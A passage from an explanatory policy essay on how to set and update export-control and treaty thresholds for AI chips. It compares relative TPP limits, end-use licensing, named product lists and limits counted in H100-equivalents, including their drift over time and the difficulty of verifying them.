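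A rule could cover every chip with at least a tenth of the TPP of the fastest one on sale. If the fastest is Blackwell Ultra, with a TPP of 60,000, the limit would be 6,000, the same as the EU's. Rubin's 8-bit speed alone gives it a TPP of 140,000, so its launch would raise the limit to at least 14,000. The rule would immediately stop covering the RTX 5090, which has a TPP of 6,704, but would still cover the H100.

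This rule keeps the gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips constant without any negotiation, which suits a government that mainly wants to preserve a lead. But an H100 doesn't become less useful to a weapons laboratory because NVIDIA has released something faster. The rule would also let one company change the law in many countries. Since a chip's TPP comes from the maker's own claims, NVIDIA could remove controls on some of its older products by claiming a higher figure for a new one. States would have to decide whether a chip that Google uses only in its own data centres counts as on sale.

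The American chip limits became much harder to design around once they used several criteria, because chipmakers could no longer avoid them by lowering a single figure. But several criteria are harder to maintain, since each figure goes out of date at its own speed and every correction needs agreement from 42 states. A group that struggles to revise one figure would have more trouble keeping four up to date.

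Listing products by name avoids the arithmetic, but the list does not cover a chip that a maker releases under a new name. Such a list works better as a supplement to a formula, showing exporters how officials have classified some well-known products, as the American guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips does.

**Control by end use.** A government can also require a licence based on what the buyer will do with a chip, whatever its speed. In Belgium, for example, exporters in Flanders and Wallonia need a licence for an unlisted item if they have grounds for suspecting that the buyer intends it for a use that the EU regulation restricts, such as weapons of mass destruction (European Commission, 2026). Such a rule can cover the rack of 72 accelerators that each stay just under 6,000, which the EU's chip limit misses.

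Wassenaar's drafting guidelines advise against building end-use tests into the dual-use list. They state that "subjective controls, which are based on end-use, should be avoided", and recommend using characteristics that industry knows and can measure. This makes sense for a common list, because officials in 42 countries could read the same data sheet and still disagree about a buyer's plans. End-use control also fails when the buyer lies convincingly or resells the goods, and an army can later use an AI chip that was first used in a hospital.

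Scheduled increases look like the most practical of these methods for a group that decides by consensus, at least for the APP limit. That limit is meant partly to release machines that have become common, and its past growth gives a fair idea of how fast it should rise. The case for scheduled increases is weaker for AI chips, because governments want to restrict them for what they can do, and a chip can stay dangerous long after it has become common. A fixed limit for AI chips, with national end-use controls below it, is probably safer, even though it will catch more consumer products every year.

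### Limits counted in H100s

Proposals for treaties on AI often measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same performance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, would require states to place any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in monitored facilities. This threshold equals two ordinary eight-GPU H100 servers, or a TPP of about 253,000, which is roughly 2% of the American threshold for data centres that serve Chinese companies.

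The unit has an obvious appeal for diplomats, who can picture 16 chips more easily than 253,000 TPP. It also stays fixed when new products appear. But an H100 has many performance figures, and the answer depends on which one the treaty uses. For a GB300 rack with 72 GPUs:

| Figure compared | H100-equivalents in the rack |
|---|---|
| Highest TPP | 273 |
| Dense 8-bit speed | 182 |
| Memory bandwidth | 172 |
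| 64-bit speed of the GPUs | 1.5 |

Four of the rack's GPUs together stay under the limit of 16 when measured by TPP, and adding a fifth exceeds it. Six stay under when measured by 8-bit speed. The treaty would therefore need a technical note much like the one for TPP, with rules on bit length and sparsity, and the states would need a way to update it when chips start using new number formats.

A treaty limit would also have to fall over time, unlike the APP export limit, which the Wassenaar states raise to release machines that have become common. A treaty against dangerous AI has to restrict what a cluster can produce, and better software lets the same cluster produce more each year. If the computing power needed for a given AI system halved every year, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to 8 after one year and 4 after two to give the same protection. A deadlock that left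 the limit unchanged would therefore loosen the treaty over time, whereas a deadlock over the APP limit makes export controls stricter.

As the limit is lowered, compliance soon becomes hard to check. At the ratio Koopmanschap and Barten use, 16 H100s need about 16 kilowatts, and satellites reliably detect only sites that draw more than 600 times as much power. Inspectors would have to rely on records of who bought the chips, which are much less complete for chips sold before the treaty began.
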